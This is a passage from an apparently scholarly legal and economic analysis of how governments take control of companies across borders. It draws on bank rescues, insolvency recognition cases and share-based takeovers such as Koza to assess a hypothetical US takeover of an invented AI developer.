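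On December 12 the Court of Appeal of Brussels ruled that under Belgian law the sales, including those to the Dutch state, were valid only if Fortis's shareholders approved them. The shareholders at first refused, and BNP Paribas did not complete its purchase until May 2009, on renegotiated terms. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision* on the later Dutch measures, the Dutch government still went ahead twelve days after the ruling and bought the ABN AMRO business from the Dutch Fortis bank for €6.5 billion, as part of a plan to merge the two.

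Dexia, another bank in much the same region, was not split up that autumn. On October 9, Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee its borrowing jointly, with Belgium covering 60.5 percent, France 36.5 percent and Luxembourg 3 percent. The Basel Committee explains that the split broadly followed how much of Dexia each country's institutional investors and public bodies owned. Bolton and Oehmke's model would predict this sort of balance between a country's share of the burden and its stake in the whole group. Two banks are a very small sample, but the contrast suggests that an agreed formula for sharing costs matters more than friendly relations between supervisors.

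### Landsbanki and the freezing order

Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, used a British branch to take online deposits from savers under the name Icesave. Iceland takes part in the European rule on bank branches, under which the home state's measures bind the host state. Iceland's regulator took control of Landsbanki on October 7, 2008. Under that rule, the British government should have left the branch's rescue or winding-up to Iceland.

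At 10 o'clock the next morning, the Treasury instead ordered a freeze on Landsbanki's assets. *The Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008* (2008) took effect ten minutes later, and ministers put it before Parliament at noon. Without a Treasury license, nobody in Britain, and no British citizen or company anywhere in the world, could move the bank's funds or make them available to it. The maximum penalty was two years in prison. The order also froze any funds related to Landsbanki that were held by Iceland's government, central bank or financial regulator, or by the committee running the bank. One news report, *Iceland bank freeze ‘used anti-terror laws’*, put the assets affected at an estimated £4 billion.

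The Treasury froze Landsbanki's funds under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which did not require it to accuse anyone of terrorism. It said it believed that a foreign government or foreign residents had acted, or were likely to act, to the detriment of the British economy. It repeated this in a notice of October 17, adding that the order did not freeze the funds of other Icelandic banks. HM Treasury's *The Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008 General Licence* (2008) had already softened the order one day after the freeze, permitting certain transactions to avoid harming third parties.

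In terms of the game, Iceland could not make a credible payment. About half of the deposits in Icelandic banks were with branches abroad, and the banks had grown too large for a country of Iceland's size to rescue. Icelandic officials were also protecting people at home. When they took over Kaupthing, a third large bank, on October 9, they announced a full guarantee for its domestic deposits and kept its domestic branches open. British ministers had reason to doubt that British savers would be treated as well. Landsbanki had already failed, so there was little to gain by keeping it whole, and the dispute was mostly over who would get the assets.

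Germany did much the same. Its regulator stopped payments at Kaupthing's German branch on October 9, although Iceland's regulator had said the branch would have enough cash to cover all deposits.

A host's decision can also hurt other hosts. Kaupthing's British subsidiary, which had its own bank on the Isle of Man, went into administration on the day of the Landsbanki freeze. Roughly half of the island bank's assets were money owed by the British subsidiary. According to the Basel Committee, savers had about £840 million in the island bank, and more than £590 million of its assets were stuck in Britain. The island's government promised up to £150 million to partly compensate the savers.

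In 2012 the Treasury told Parliament that the freeze had no direct impact on Kaupthing's failure (Parallel Parliament, 2012). The House of Commons Treasury Committee had taken a harsher view of the freeze, writing that Britain had become an active participant in Iceland's financial turmoil, as the Government of Iceland (2009) was keen to point out. Both statements can be true, because a freeze with no direct impact could still have damaged confidence. But the freeze cannot have started the run, because Kaupthing's British customers had been withdrawing their savings since September.

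Britain's order freezing Landsbanki's assets damaged its relations with Iceland. Icelanders felt that an ally had branded them as terrorists, and their government took legal advice on having the order overturned (Government of Iceland, 2009). Britain lifted it in June 2009, after eight months. The committee running Landsbanki welcomed this as a step toward getting the best price for the assets and dividing the money fairly among all creditors (LBI, *The British Parliament passed the Statutory Instrument Landsbanki Freezing (Revocation) Order 2009*, 2009).

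### What changes with a solvent AI developer

Fortis was running out of cash and Landsbanki had failed, but a government might take over a financially healthy AI developer, and the host would then have different interests. The following is inferred from the bank cases and the game and does not describe any existing arrangement.

Suppose the US government takes control of Northmoor, the invented developer with a research subsidiary in England, a sales company in Ireland and copies of its weights in Norway and the UAE. The host governments could lose tax revenue, jobs, access to the company's models, and the influence they had over a private firm that wanted to stay on good terms with them, though nobody would be asking them to share a loss.

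Some of these differences make a host less likely to defect. The English research subsidiary is worth much less without Northmoor's weights and computers, and its researchers can resign. If seizing it would give Britain 10 instead of 36, Britain has no reason to do so. A solvent company also does not lose €35.9 billion of deposits in a week, so the governments may have more time to negotiate, unless the home state is rushing because it fears a model will be stolen or released.

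The home state can also make a more credible offer, because it can supply access to a model month after month. The host then does not have to give up everything at the start in return for a promise. If the United States stopped supplying access, for example, Britain could stop cooperating. This makes the relationship more like a repeated game than a weekend bank rescue. The arrangement is less attractive to a host that dislikes depending on the United States.

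Other differences make defection more likely. The most serious is the host's fear that the home state might use the models for spying or war, or cut off foreign customers. Money is poor compensation for this, and a promise of good behavior is hard to check and may not bind the next president. In the invented example, a one-in-seven chance of ending up with 10 was enough to make the host seize. If the host instead fears an outcome 100 worse than the promised 40, a one-in-twenty chance is enough, because it lowers the host's expected result to 35.

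A host may also object to the takeover itself. When a bank fails, the home and host governments both want to stop the panic, even if they disagree about who should pay. But the British government might have been happy with Northmoor under private ownership and see no reason to support the American plan. The Treasury's stated ground for freezing Landsbanki's funds did not depend on the bank being insolvent, and another government could use a similar power against a healthy company. Outside banking, China restricted exports from the chipmaker Nexperia's Chinese operations in 2025 after the Dutch government intervened in the company.

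The UAE would be more tempted than Britain to keep the local assets, because the data center there has both the weights and the computers to run them. Keeping them would give it a working model at once, though the model would fall behind as Northmoor trained better ones. The harm to the United States would depend on why it took over the company. If it wanted a share of the profits, it would lose some customers, but if it wanted to contain a dangerous model, a single copy outside its control could defeat the purpose. In that case, the UAE would know that the United States was willing to pay it a great deal.

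Host governments may not sign an agreement at all. Many countries with a global bank also host other countries' banks, so they can expect both to give help and to ask for it. But most leading AI developers have American or Chinese parent companies, so Norway would almost always be the host. By Bolton and Oehmke's reasoning, it would want something in return before any crisis. The closest equivalent to assigning capital in advance might be a guaranteed amount of computing power or model access that Norway keeps regardless of who owns the company.

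## Laws that give foreign rescues and takeovers effect

A host government that wants to help with a foreign takeover still needs a law that lets it. Suppose Norway approves of the US government's takeover of Northmoor, the invented AI developer, but a supplier sues the company in Oslo. Unless Norwegian law gives effect to the takeover, the judge may treat Northmoor's debts and contracts as though it had never happened. Governments have written such laws mainly for failing banks and bankrupt companies.

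### Three routes for a bank resolution

A bank resolution can take effect abroad through a recognition statute, a supportive measure or a contract clause. In its 2015 principles on the subject, the FSB urged countries to pass comprehensive statutes and treated contract clauses as critical until they did.

Under Britain's *Banking Act 2009*, a foreign resolution that the Bank of England recognizes has the same legal effect as if British authorities had carried it out under British law. If the foreign authority has turned a bond into shares, for example, the bondholder can no longer sue in London for the old debt.

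Britain can also take supportive measures. The Bank of England's *International co-ordination* web page gives the example of property transfers like those in the Key Attributes.

The contract route exists because a home authority cannot count on either kind of help. Suppose a German bank has sold bonds governed by New York law, and the German authority cancels half the debt. A New York judge might not accept that a German official can rewrite a New York contract. Article 55 of the EU's Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive of 2014 therefore requires EU banks to include a clause in most such contracts in which the creditor agrees to be bound if an EU authority writes the debt down or converts it into shares. The judge can then enforce the contract as written, without deciding how far German law reaches. Banks use similar clauses to stop trading partners from ending their contracts as soon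 as a resolution begins.

The main weakness of a contract clause is that it binds only the parties who agreed to it. It does not affect older contracts or prevent a host government from seizing a building.

### When a host may refuse

Section 89H of the British act sets out how recognition works. When a foreign authority notifies the Bank of England of a resolution, the Bank must recognize it, refuse to recognize it, or recognize only part of it. The Treasury has to approve the decision. The foreign measure must deal with a bank that has failed or is likely to fail, and its aims and expected results must be broadly comparable to those of a British resolution. If it passes that test, the *Special Resolution Regime*, as this part of the act is called, allows refusal on only five grounds:

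- Recognition would harm financial stability in the United Kingdom.
- The Bank of England needs to take its own action on the foreign bank's British branch.
- Creditors in Britain would, because of their location, get worse treatment than creditors with similar rights in the home country.
- Recognition would have material fiscal implications for the United Kingdom.
- Recognition would breach the Human Rights Act 1998.

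The EU's rules are nearly the same, since Britain introduced section 89H in 2015 to carry out the EU directive. Under Article 94, if a foreign bank has subsidiaries or important branches in several member states, the national authorities try to reach a joint decision. If they cannot agree, each decides for itself. The grounds for refusal in Article 95 match the British ones, except that the last is broader and lets a member state refuse if the effects of recognition would be contrary to its national law.

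A closed list of grounds limits a host country less than it appears to. Under rules like these, British ministers could have defended the Landsbanki freeze by citing unequal treatment of savers, public cost and probably financial stability.

As of April 2026, the Bank of England had made one decision under section 89H, in May 2021, when it recognized the bail-in of four English-law loans to PrivatBank, which Ukraine had nationalized in December 2016. The section sets no deadline, so the Bank encourages foreign authorities to contact it before they act. Parliament can also exclude a firm from this recognition process for political reasons. Since December 2022, the Bank has had no duty to decide whether to recognize a foreign resolution of anyone under Britain's Russia sanctions, or of a company that such a person owns or controls (Better Regulation, *Disapplication of Banking Act 2009 requirement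 to recognise third-country resolution actions*, 2022).

### Novo Banco and the Oak loan

Before Brexit, British courts had to accept bank resolutions from other EU countries, and the five grounds for refusal did not apply. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Goldman Sachs International v Novo Banco SA* (2018).

On June 30, 2014, Oak Finance, a Luxembourg company, agreed to lend about $835 million to Banco Espírito Santo, a Portuguese bank. Goldman Sachs had arranged the loan. English law governed it, and both sides agreed to take any dispute to the English courts. Within weeks the bank was in serious trouble, and on August 3 Portugal's central bank set up a new bank, Novo Banco, and moved most of the old bank's assets and debts into it. Creditors whose loans were left behind had claims on a failed bank instead of a healthy one.

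Portuguese law barred the central bank from moving a debt owed to anyone who held more than 2 percent of the old bank's shares. On December 22, the central bank concluded that Oak had made the loan on behalf of Goldman Sachs and that Goldman was over the limit, so it declared that the loan had never moved to Novo Banco. Goldman denied both points. A repayment of about $53 million fell due a week later, and Gatehouse Chambers records that nobody paid it.

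Goldman and other investors who had acquired Oak's rights, including New Zealand's public pension fund, sued Novo Banco in London. They asked the court to accept the August transfer and disregard the December decision. The first judge ruled for them, the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling, and in July 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously found for Novo Banco.

The case turned on the 2001 EU rules that give a home state's measures the same effect abroad as they have at home, which Britain had set aside in the Landsbanki case. Lord Sumption reasoned that a court could not accept the August transfer while ignoring a later decision that settled, under Portuguese law, what the transfer had included. Otherwise the old bank would owe the debt in Portugal while English courts held the new bank liable for it.

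The investors also argued that the December decision was only provisional, because they were challenging it in the Portuguese courts. Sumption replied that under Portuguese law it was binding until a Portuguese court set it aside, so only a Portuguese court could correct any mistake the central bank had made about Goldman's shareholding. The lenders were therefore bound by the Portuguese central bank's decision, even though it was made more than four months after the transfer and they had an English contract with an English jurisdiction clause.

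Brexit ended this automatic effect for new cases. Section 89H does not apply to measures that EU authorities took before the end of 2020, according to Better Regulation's *Transitional provisions*, so Portugal's 2014 decisions presumably keep their old status. A new Portuguese resolution would need the Bank of England's recognition, as Ukraine's did. Sumption's reasoning may still be persuasive once the Bank has recognized a measure, since it would be odd to accept a foreign transfer but ignore the foreign law that defines it. But a correction like the December decision might now count as a separate measure that needs its own recognition.

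### The Model Law and Chapter 15

Companies that are not financial firms come under ordinary insolvency law. In 1997, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafted a Model Law on Cross-Border Insolvency for countries to copy into their own legislation. By early 2018, 43 states had adopted it, according to the law firm Michelmores (2018). The United States adopted it in 2005 as Chapter 15 of the Bankruptcy Code, and Britain did so through the Cross-Border Insolvency Regulations 2006. Neither country requires a foreign state to have adopted the Model Law too.

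The person running the foreign proceeding asks a local court to recognize it. The court first decides whether it meets the legal definition of a "foreign proceeding". The British regulations require a collective judicial or administrative proceeding under "a law relating to insolvency". A foreign court must control or supervise the company's assets and affairs for the purpose of reorganization or liquidation. The American definition is slightly wider because it also includes proceedings under laws on the adjustment of debt.

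If the proceeding is in the country where the company has its main center of business, recognition automatically halts lawsuits against the company and seizures of its local assets. In the United States, the foreign administrator can also run the company's American business. Any further help is up to the judge. For example, the administrator needs a specific order to take assets out of the country for distribution or to enforce a plan that reduces what creditors are owed. An American judge weighs comity and fairness to creditors before granting such an order. Courts in both countries can refuse anything "manifestly contrary" to public policy, a standard that is deliberately hard to meet.

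English law has an unusual exception, the Gibbs rule, which dates from an 1890 case. Under this rule, a foreign insolvency proceeding cannot cancel or reduce a debt governed by English law unless the creditor has taken part in the proceeding or otherwise accepted its authority. The Court of Appeal applied the rule in *Bakhshiyeva v Sberbank of Russia* in December 2018, when it refused to permanently block two creditors of an Azerbaijani bank from pursuing their English-law claims.

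### Agrokor

The closest precedent for a state-led takeover of a large non-financial company under these laws is Agrokor, a Croatian food group. It owned Croatia's biggest supermarket chain, employed about 60,000 people in four countries and had annual revenue of roughly €6.5 billion, equivalent to about 15 percent of Croatia's GDP. In early 2017 it was running out of money.

Croatia passed a special law within weeks, and on April 10, 2017, a court in Zagreb put Agrokor into *extraordinary administration*. The law was open to any group with more than 5,000 employees and debts of at least 7.5 billion kuna (about €1 billion), but everyone understood that Agrokor had prompted it. Judge Martin Glenn, who handled the American case, describes the law's terms in *In re Agrokor d.d.* (2018).

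The court appointed an administrator proposed by the government, and the government could later ask the court to replace this person. The administrator took over from the owners and directors, reported to a ministry every month and needed the ministry's approval to hire advisers. During the administration, creditors could not sue or seize assets. A creditors' committee had to approve large transactions, and the creditors would vote on a final settlement of the debts.

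The law covered 77 Croatian companies. About 80 others abroad, mostly in Slovenia, Serbia and Bosnia and Herzegovina, were not part of the proceeding. But Agrokor itself had foreign creditors and owned property abroad, including a majority stake in the Slovenian retailer Mercator. Its administrator therefore asked courts in seven countries to recognize the proceeding.

| Court | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
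| England, High Court | November 9, 2017 | Recognized |
| Serbia, Commercial Appellate Court | November 13, 2017 | Refused |
| Switzerland, court in Zug | February 2, 2018 | Recognized |
| Montenegro | by February 2018 | Refused |
| Slovenia, Supreme Court | March 14, 2018 | Refused |
| Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina | by March 2018 | Refused |
| United States, bankruptcy court in New York | September and October 2018 | Recognized, with the debt settlement |

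In England, Sberbank, a Russian bank that claimed more than €1 billion, opposed recognition because it would halt the arbitration the bank had started in London. Sberbank argued that the Croatian law was not really about insolvency, that the government rather than a court was in charge, and that the proceeding lumped many companies together.

The High Court rejected each argument, as Michelmores explain. It held that a law could count as an insolvency law if insolvency was one of several possible grounds for starting the proceeding. Court supervision could be indirect or only potential, so the government's large role did not rule it out. The court did not need to decide about the whole group, because the administrator had asked for recognition of Agrokor alone. Creditors might be paid in a different order than under English law, but that did not come close to violating public policy.

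Four days later, Serbia's appeal court reached the opposite result, although Serbia had also adopted the Model Law. It found that the Croatian law aimed to protect "the interests of the state" rather than settle creditors' claims collectively. The Montenegrin court gave almost the same reason. In Bosnia, the court held that Croatia's economic stability did not justify overriding the Federation's legal order.

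Slovenia's Supreme Court relied on public policy, objecting that the law did not guarantee equal treatment of creditors and that Croatia's government chose the administrator. Sladic (2018), in *The Pitfalls of International Insolvency and State Interventionism in Slovenia*, adds that the court was troubled by the administrator's power to pay some creditors early without the creditors' committee's consent. The judges gave no weight to the English ruling, reasoning that common law treats insolvency very differently.

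The American court had more information because it ruled later, after creditors had voted for a settlement in July 2018. Under the settlement, holders of the main foreign loans and bonds could expect to recover about 51 percent. Excluding companies connected to Agrokor, creditors with 78.5 percent of the claims supported it. Nobody objected in New York, and Glenn found that creditors had received proper notice, had been able to take part, and would do better than in a liquidation.

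The Gibbs rule posed the hard question for Glenn because English law governed about 64 percent of the debt that the settlement would reduce. Kirkland & Ellis' *Agrokor's Landmark Dual Recognition Proceedings in the U.K. and U.S* (2018), written by the administrator's own lawyers, clearly explains his decision. Glenn thought the rule could give creditors with English-law claims more than others in the same position, and that it clashed with the purpose of the Model Law. He enforced the whole settlement in the United States. But he could not stop a creditor from suing in England, and he warned that the settlement would almost certainly fail if the English courts refused to recognize it.

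The courts mostly agreed on how the Croatian law worked but asked different questions about it. Courts in neighboring countries asked whose interests it served. They had good grounds for answering that it served Croatia's, since its purpose under its first article is to keep companies of systemic importance to Croatia running. The English and American courts asked whether the proceeding met the Model Law's definition of a foreign proceeding and treated creditors fairly enough. I think their approach is truer to the Model Law, whose public policy exception is meant to be narrow, but the Slovenian judges ruled before any creditor had voted and had to assume more.

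Local interests may also have mattered. The courts that refused were in countries where Agrokor had subsidiaries, suppliers and shops, while its ties to England and New York were mainly loans and bonds. None of the courts gave this as a reason, but it fits how host countries have behaved in banking crises.

The EU's insolvency regulation gives automatic effect to proceedings from other member states only if the type of proceeding is on an official list. Croatia's new law was not on the list when the English and Slovenian courts ruled. The EU added it through a regulation signed on July 4, 2018, the day of the creditors' vote. Lowenthal (2018), in *Creditors' Contractual Autonomy Does Not Trump the Value of Bankruptcy Law*, describes this as recognition across the EU. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2018/946* (2018) shows that Ireland and Denmark were not bound. The change's effect on a proceeding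 that had opened 15 months earlier is less clear.

The settlement took effect in April 2019, and a new group called Fortenova took over the business. That December, the Slovenian competition agency temporarily seized Agrokor's Mercator shares to secure a €53.9 million fine for failing to notify a merger, and a court in Ljubljana rejected Agrokor's appeal. The agency acted under ordinary competition law, so recognition of the Croatian proceeding would not necessarily have stopped the seizure.

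### A safety takeover of a solvent company

Agrokor was insolvent, but a government might also take over a company that is paying all its bills. Suppose Congress passes a law allowing the government to take over an AI developer whose model it considers dangerous, and the government uses it on Northmoor, which is solvent. The government's appointee then asks the High Court in London to recognize the takeover.

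The most obvious obstacle is the requirement of "a law relating to insolvency". A law triggered only by danger would not meet it. Congress might add insolvency as an alternative trigger, and a literal reading of the English Agrokor ruling could then help, because the law in that case qualified even though insolvency was only one possible ground. RPC's *In the Matter of Agrokor DD* notes that the judge even accepted that some companies in the group were not insolvent. But Agrokor itself was in deep financial trouble, and the ruling was about a rescue.

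A later English decision reached the opposite conclusion. In 2020, a judge ended the recognition of a Bermudian winding-up of Sturgeon Central Asia Balanced Fund, a solvent investment fund, because the Model Law was meant for companies that were insolvent or in severe financial distress. American courts have been more flexible. In 2009, a bankruptcy judge in Nevada recognized the voluntary winding-up of Betcorp, a solvent Australian gambling company. But Betcorp was closing down and paying off its creditors, whereas the government would want Northmoor to keep operating.

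The other parts of the definition also pose problems. The proceeding must be collective, meaning that it deals with creditors as a group, but Northmoor's creditors would simply go on being paid. A court must have some control over the company. A presidential order alone would not provide that, though the English standard is easy to meet if Congress gives a judge a real role. The purpose must also be reorganization or liquidation, and preventing the release of a model is neither. In 2022, a New York bankruptcy judge refused to recognize a Cayman Islands proceeding in which court-appointed officials had taken control of Global Cord Blood, a company accused of fraud. The judge saw the proceeding as an effort to fix the company's governance and investigate wrongdoing, not as a collective proceeding for creditors. A safety takeover would resemble that case much more than Agrokor.

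Recognition would also give the government less than it might want. It would protect Northmoor Inc.'s own property in Britain, including its shares in the English research subsidiary, from creditors, but would not bring the subsidiary itself, with its staff and computers, into the American proceeding.

### What would cover an AI developer today

None of the bank recognition laws would give effect to a foreign state's takeover of an AI developer. Section 89H applies to banks, building societies, credit unions, investment firms and their parent companies, and the EU directive is also limited to financial firms. Parliament has extended the British system to foreign clearing houses, as Better Regulation's *Third-country resolution actions* shows, so it could extend it again. To cover AI developers, though, it would first have to decide what counts as failure, because the current test is whether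 a firm has failed or is likely to, and Northmoor has not failed.

The Model Law would cover an AI developer that became insolvent. If Northmoor ran out of money and entered Chapter 11, its managers could ask for recognition in Britain. A special American law modeled on Croatia's might also qualify, particularly if a court appointed the administrator and creditors had a vote. The Agrokor case suggests that some hosts would still refuse recognition if the law's stated purpose was to protect American interests. Chapter 15 would apply in the reverse case, such as a British rescue of an insolvent London developer with data centers in Texas. The EU automatically recognizes only listed insolvency proceedings that open in a member state, so its rules would not help an American takeover.

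Contract clauses are the only one of these routes that a solvent developer can already use. Northmoor could ask the owner of its UAE data center to agree in advance to take instructions from whoever controls Northmoor Inc. under American law, and to keep the service running after a takeover. The US government would then have a contractual claim against an owner who refused to cooperate, but the UAE authorities would not be a party to the agreement.

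## Taking control through the parent company's shares

A government that takes over a solvent company can avoid most of these recognition laws by acting as a shareholder. It takes the parent company's shares at home, replaces the parent's board, and has the new board use the parent's votes to change the directors of the foreign subsidiaries. No host authority has to approve a resolution, because the parent already had the right to choose those directors.

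Suppose the US government takes all the shares of Northmoor Inc., the fictional AI developer, under an act of Congress. Delaware law treats shares in a Delaware corporation as located in Delaware, wherever their owners live, so the government is acting on property in its own territory. The government elects a new board, which then votes Northmoor Inc.'s shares in its English research subsidiary and its Irish subsidiary to appoint new directors at both. The English subsidiary still owns its computers and employs its researchers, and Northmoor Inc. still owns the English subsidiary. No property in England or Ireland changes owner, so the takeover does not breach the territorial limit, the rule that a state cannot change title to property in another state.

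### Spain's seizure of Rumasa

The leading English case on this route is *Williams & Humbert Ltd v W&H Trade Marks (Jersey) Ltd*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 1985. Two years earlier, the Spanish government had seized Rumasa, a conglomerate owned by the Ruiz-Mateos family, by taking its shares. Rumasa owned Williams & Humbert, an English sherry company. Before the seizure, the trademarks for the company's best-known sherry, Dry Sack, had passed to a family-controlled Jersey company. Under its new management, Williams & Humbert sued to get them back. In a related case, other companies from the group sued over money they said the family had diverted.

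The family replied that English courts do not enforce the penal laws of foreign states, and that a ruling for the companies would help Spain complete a confiscation. Lord Templeman, who gave the leading speech, answered that there was nothing left to enforce, because Spain had taken the shares in Spain before the English proceedings began. The claims belonged to the companies and arose under English private law. The companies might never have sued if the family had stayed in charge, but he considered that irrelevant.

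It makes sense for foreign courts to hear a company's claims after a state takes its shares. When a state nationalizes a railway this way, customers and former directors still owe the company what they owed before. If foreign courts refused to hear its claims, anyone abroad who had taken the company's money could keep it.

Templeman also stated a wider rule that an English court will recognize a foreign state's compulsory purchase of property that has come under that state's control, and "will decline to consider the merits of compulsory acquisition". He allowed an exception where the foreign law offends human rights, citing *Oppenheimer v Cattermole*, a case about the Nazi decree that stripped Jews of German nationality. One of the judges in that case thought the decree infringed human rights so gravely that English courts should refuse to treat it as law.

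On this reasoning, an English court would not ask whether the United States had been wise to take over Northmoor. If a founder had moved some of the English subsidiary's research to a private company before the takeover, the subsidiary's new directors could sue to recover it.

### The Koza case and the authority of a new board

Williams & Humbert's new managers were already in charge when they went to court. Turkey's takeover of the gold-mining company Koza Altin in 2015 led to a longer dispute, because the company's former chairman would not let the new board take control of its English subsidiary.

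*Koza Ltd & Anor. v Koza Altin Işletmeleri AS* (Flaux, 2022), the main judgment of the Court of Appeal, describes how the dispute began. Akin Ipek's family controlled Koza Altin and a wider group that included newspapers, some of which had reported corruption allegations against President Erdoğan. In March 2014 Koza Altin set up an English subsidiary, Koza Ltd, to pursue mining projects abroad, and gave it £60 million. On September 1, 2015, one of the newspapers published an article critical of the government, and the same day police searched the group's headquarters over allegations that included financing terrorism. Ipek denies any crime and says the government wanted to silence an opponent and take the group's assets. In 2018 an English judge refused to extradite him, finding the prosecution politically motivated.

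Ten days after the search, Koza Ltd issued two £1 shares, one to Ipek and one to his brother, who later dropped out. These "A" shares had no votes and earned no dividends. But under Koza Ltd's amended constitution, nobody could appoint or remove a director, change the constitution or voluntarily wind up the company while it was solvent without the A shareholders' written consent. A share like these, which has little economic value but lets its holder block changes to a company's board or constitution, is called an *entrenched share*.

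On October 26, 45 days after Koza Ltd issued the shares, a criminal court judge in Ankara named Süer put trustees in charge of its parent, Koza Altin. The parent owned all of Koza Ltd's ordinary shares but apparently could not replace Koza Ltd's directors. On July 19, 2016, days after a failed coup in Turkey, the trustees had Koza Altin demand a shareholders' meeting to replace Ipek with three of the trustees. They later called the meeting themselves, for August 17, but Ipek and Koza Ltd obtained an injunction the day before. Even without the injunction, the trustees would have needed four weeks to change the board. Many wholly owned subsidiaries have rules that let the parent replace directors much faster, simply by giving notice.

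Ipek argued that the A share gave him a veto. He also argued that the trustees could not speak for Koza Altin in England at all, because they owed their position to a corrupt judgment. This second argument first went to the Supreme Court on a question of jurisdiction, which Ipek lost in 2019. He and Koza Ltd raised the argument again in a new claim in 2021.

The High Court judge, Trower, rejected this argument by analogy with Williams & Humbert. Everyone agreed that the new directors were validly in office under Turkish law. The directors were using shareholder rights that Koza Altin had held under English law since long before the takeover. According to a summary by One Essex Court, a barristers' chambers, Trower considered the allegations about the Turkish criminal proceedings legally irrelevant.

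The Court of Appeal reached the same result in October 2022 but disagreed with Trower's reasoning. Flaux pointed out that Williams & Humbert was about a foreign law, and that English courts examine foreign judgments more closely than foreign laws. During the hearing, one of the judges imagined a country so corrupt that its judges appointed company boards without applying any law. On Trower's approach, an English court would have to accept those boards. Flaux thought this could not be right. If directors owe their position to a corrupt judgment, an English court may refuse to recognize their authority, even if they are validly in office in their own country.

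Ipek still lost, partly because Turkey had changed the legal basis of the takeover. In September 2016 an emergency decree let the government transfer the trustees' powers to a state fund, which then appointed a new board. By 2021 the directors owed their position to the decree and the fund's decisions, and no longer to Süer's judgment. The *act of state doctrine* therefore protected them. Under this doctrine, courts treat a recognized foreign government's official acts on its own territory as valid. Flaux described the exceptions as narrow. His examples were the Nazi nationality decree and Iraq's seizure of Kuwaiti aircraft, and he agreed with Trower that Ipek's complaints were nothing like these.

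Flaux added that Ipek would have lost even if the case had depended entirely on the 2015 judgment. Turkey's Constitutional Court had reviewed that judgment and rejected Ipek's complaints in a reasoned decision of about 30 pages, and the European Court of Human Rights had dismissed his application in 2021. When a higher court has reviewed a suspect judgment, an English court will normally accept the result unless the higher court itself acted in bad faith.

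The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in February 2023. The decision strongly supports the share route, because the English courts found that Ipek's challenge did not merit a trial, even though another English judge had found that his prosecution was politically motivated. An American takeover of Northmoor under a proper statute would presumably raise fewer doubts.

In the Agrokor case, the Croatian court's role helped the takeover qualify for recognition as an insolvency proceeding. With the share route, however, a government may be better off acting by decree than through a court, because English judges examine a foreign judge's decision more closely than a foreign minister's. This matters mainly for countries whose courts have a poor reputation, since an English judge would have little reason to suspect an ordinary American court order.

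Turkey also got this far without owning the shares, because the trustees and the state fund had only managed Koza Altin on behalf of its existing shareholders. Turkey's Court of Cassation did not order the group confiscated until April 2023, more than seven years after the trustees arrived, and President Erdoğan moved the privately held shares to the sovereign wealth fund in August 2024. A government that only wants to direct a company can therefore replace its board and leave ownership for later.

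### Ten years outside the English subsidiary

The Court of Appeal had accepted that Koza Altin's new directors could act for it in England, but Ipek still had his share, and he was now Koza Ltd's only director. Nobody had decided whether the share was valid. Koza Ltd and Ipek had sued over it in 2016, and Koza Altin had counterclaimed, but according to *Koza Altin İşletmeleri AŞ v Koza Ltd & Anor* (Thompsell, 2025), neither side had done anything to bring that dispute to trial. In the meantime, the High Court made about 18 interim orders to try to keep things as they were. Under these orders, Koza Altin could not remove Ipek, and Koza Ltd could spend money only in the ordinary course of business.

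Koza Ltd still spent most of its money. It had about £67 million in cash at the end of 2016 and just over £7 million in liquid funds in January 2025. Its mining projects had produced no income, though Ipek maintained that they were still valuable. The 2020 appeal *Koza Ltd and Another v Koza Altin Isletmeleri As* concerned an injunction that stopped Koza Ltd and Ipek from using £3 million of the company's assets to fund an international arbitration claim. Thompsell noted earlier findings that Ipek had used company money for litigation that benefited himself and had paid himself too much as a director.

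In 2022 Koza Altin discovered that Koza Ltd had transferred 99 percent of its interest in its main mining project, in Alaska, to a Delaware subsidiary for $100. Ipek was apparently considering making his argument about the directors' authority again in Delaware if he lost control of Koza Ltd in England. In June the court restricted what Koza Ltd could do with any of its assets, and a month later it tightened the limits on spending. Individual payments of £2,500 or more generally needed Koza Altin's agreement or the court's permission. In January 2023 both sides consented to a further order barring Ipek and Koza Ltd from repeating the argument in the United States.

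By September 2025 Koza Altin had been kept off its subsidiary's board for nearly a decade. The two sides had made 25 court applications and had 17 hearings in the High Court, four in the Court of Appeal and one in the Supreme Court.

Koza Altin had already asked the High Court in August 2024 to wind up Koza Ltd, a step that the A share did not block. It relied on a law that lets a judge close a company when this is "just and equitable". It argued that it owned the whole economic value of a company run by a hostile director it could not dismiss. It wanted the judge to decide without a trial.

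At the July 2025 hearing, Ipek offered to promise the court that he would accept the authority of Koza Altin's directors in everything Koza Altin could lawfully do as a shareholder of Koza Ltd. He kept the right to keep challenging the confiscation in Turkey and before the European Court of Human Rights. This promise probably saved him from losing that day. Under Koza Ltd's constitution, shareholders can instruct the directors by special resolution. Koza Altin had all the votes, but Ipek had always reserved the right to ignore its instructions. Thompsell saw no reason why Koza Altin could not now order him to stop paying consultants, sell the mining projects and return the money to it, even though he would remain a director.

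Thompsell wrote that without the promise he would have found that the circumstances justified winding up Koza Ltd. The promise gave Ipek a realistic argument that the deadlock had ended, so the judge refused to order a winding-up without a trial. The petition remains open, and Koza Altin can apply again if Ipek ignores lawful resolutions. Koza Altin changed its name to Türk Altın İşletmeleri in November 2025, and its accounts show that it had not yet regained control of Koza Ltd. Its *Interim Financial Statements as of March 31, 2026* (2026) describe the legal proceedings over Koza Ltd as ongoing and list the company as a financial investment at cost.

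The power to give directions also has limits. Koza Altin had earlier told Koza Ltd to sell the Alaska project on terms that would send later royalties, and possibly the initial payment, straight to Koza Altin. Thompsell struggled to see how this could be in Koza Ltd's interests, and thought it might be an unlawful way of paying money to a shareholder. He thought an instruction to sell to an independent buyer, with Koza Ltd receiving the price, would be much harder to resist. By the same reasoning, the US government could probably have Northmoor's English subsidiary stop a project or sell its computers, but an order to give its research to the American parent for nothing might be open to challenge.

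Another part of the ruling helps governments that use this route. Ipek argued that Koza Altin did not deserve the court's help because of how Turkey had treated him. Thompsell replied that the state's actions were not Koza Altin's, even though the state's nominees might control the company. A company that a government has taken over is still a separate legal person, and an English court will judge it mainly by its own actions.

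### What an entrenched share could do to an AI takeover

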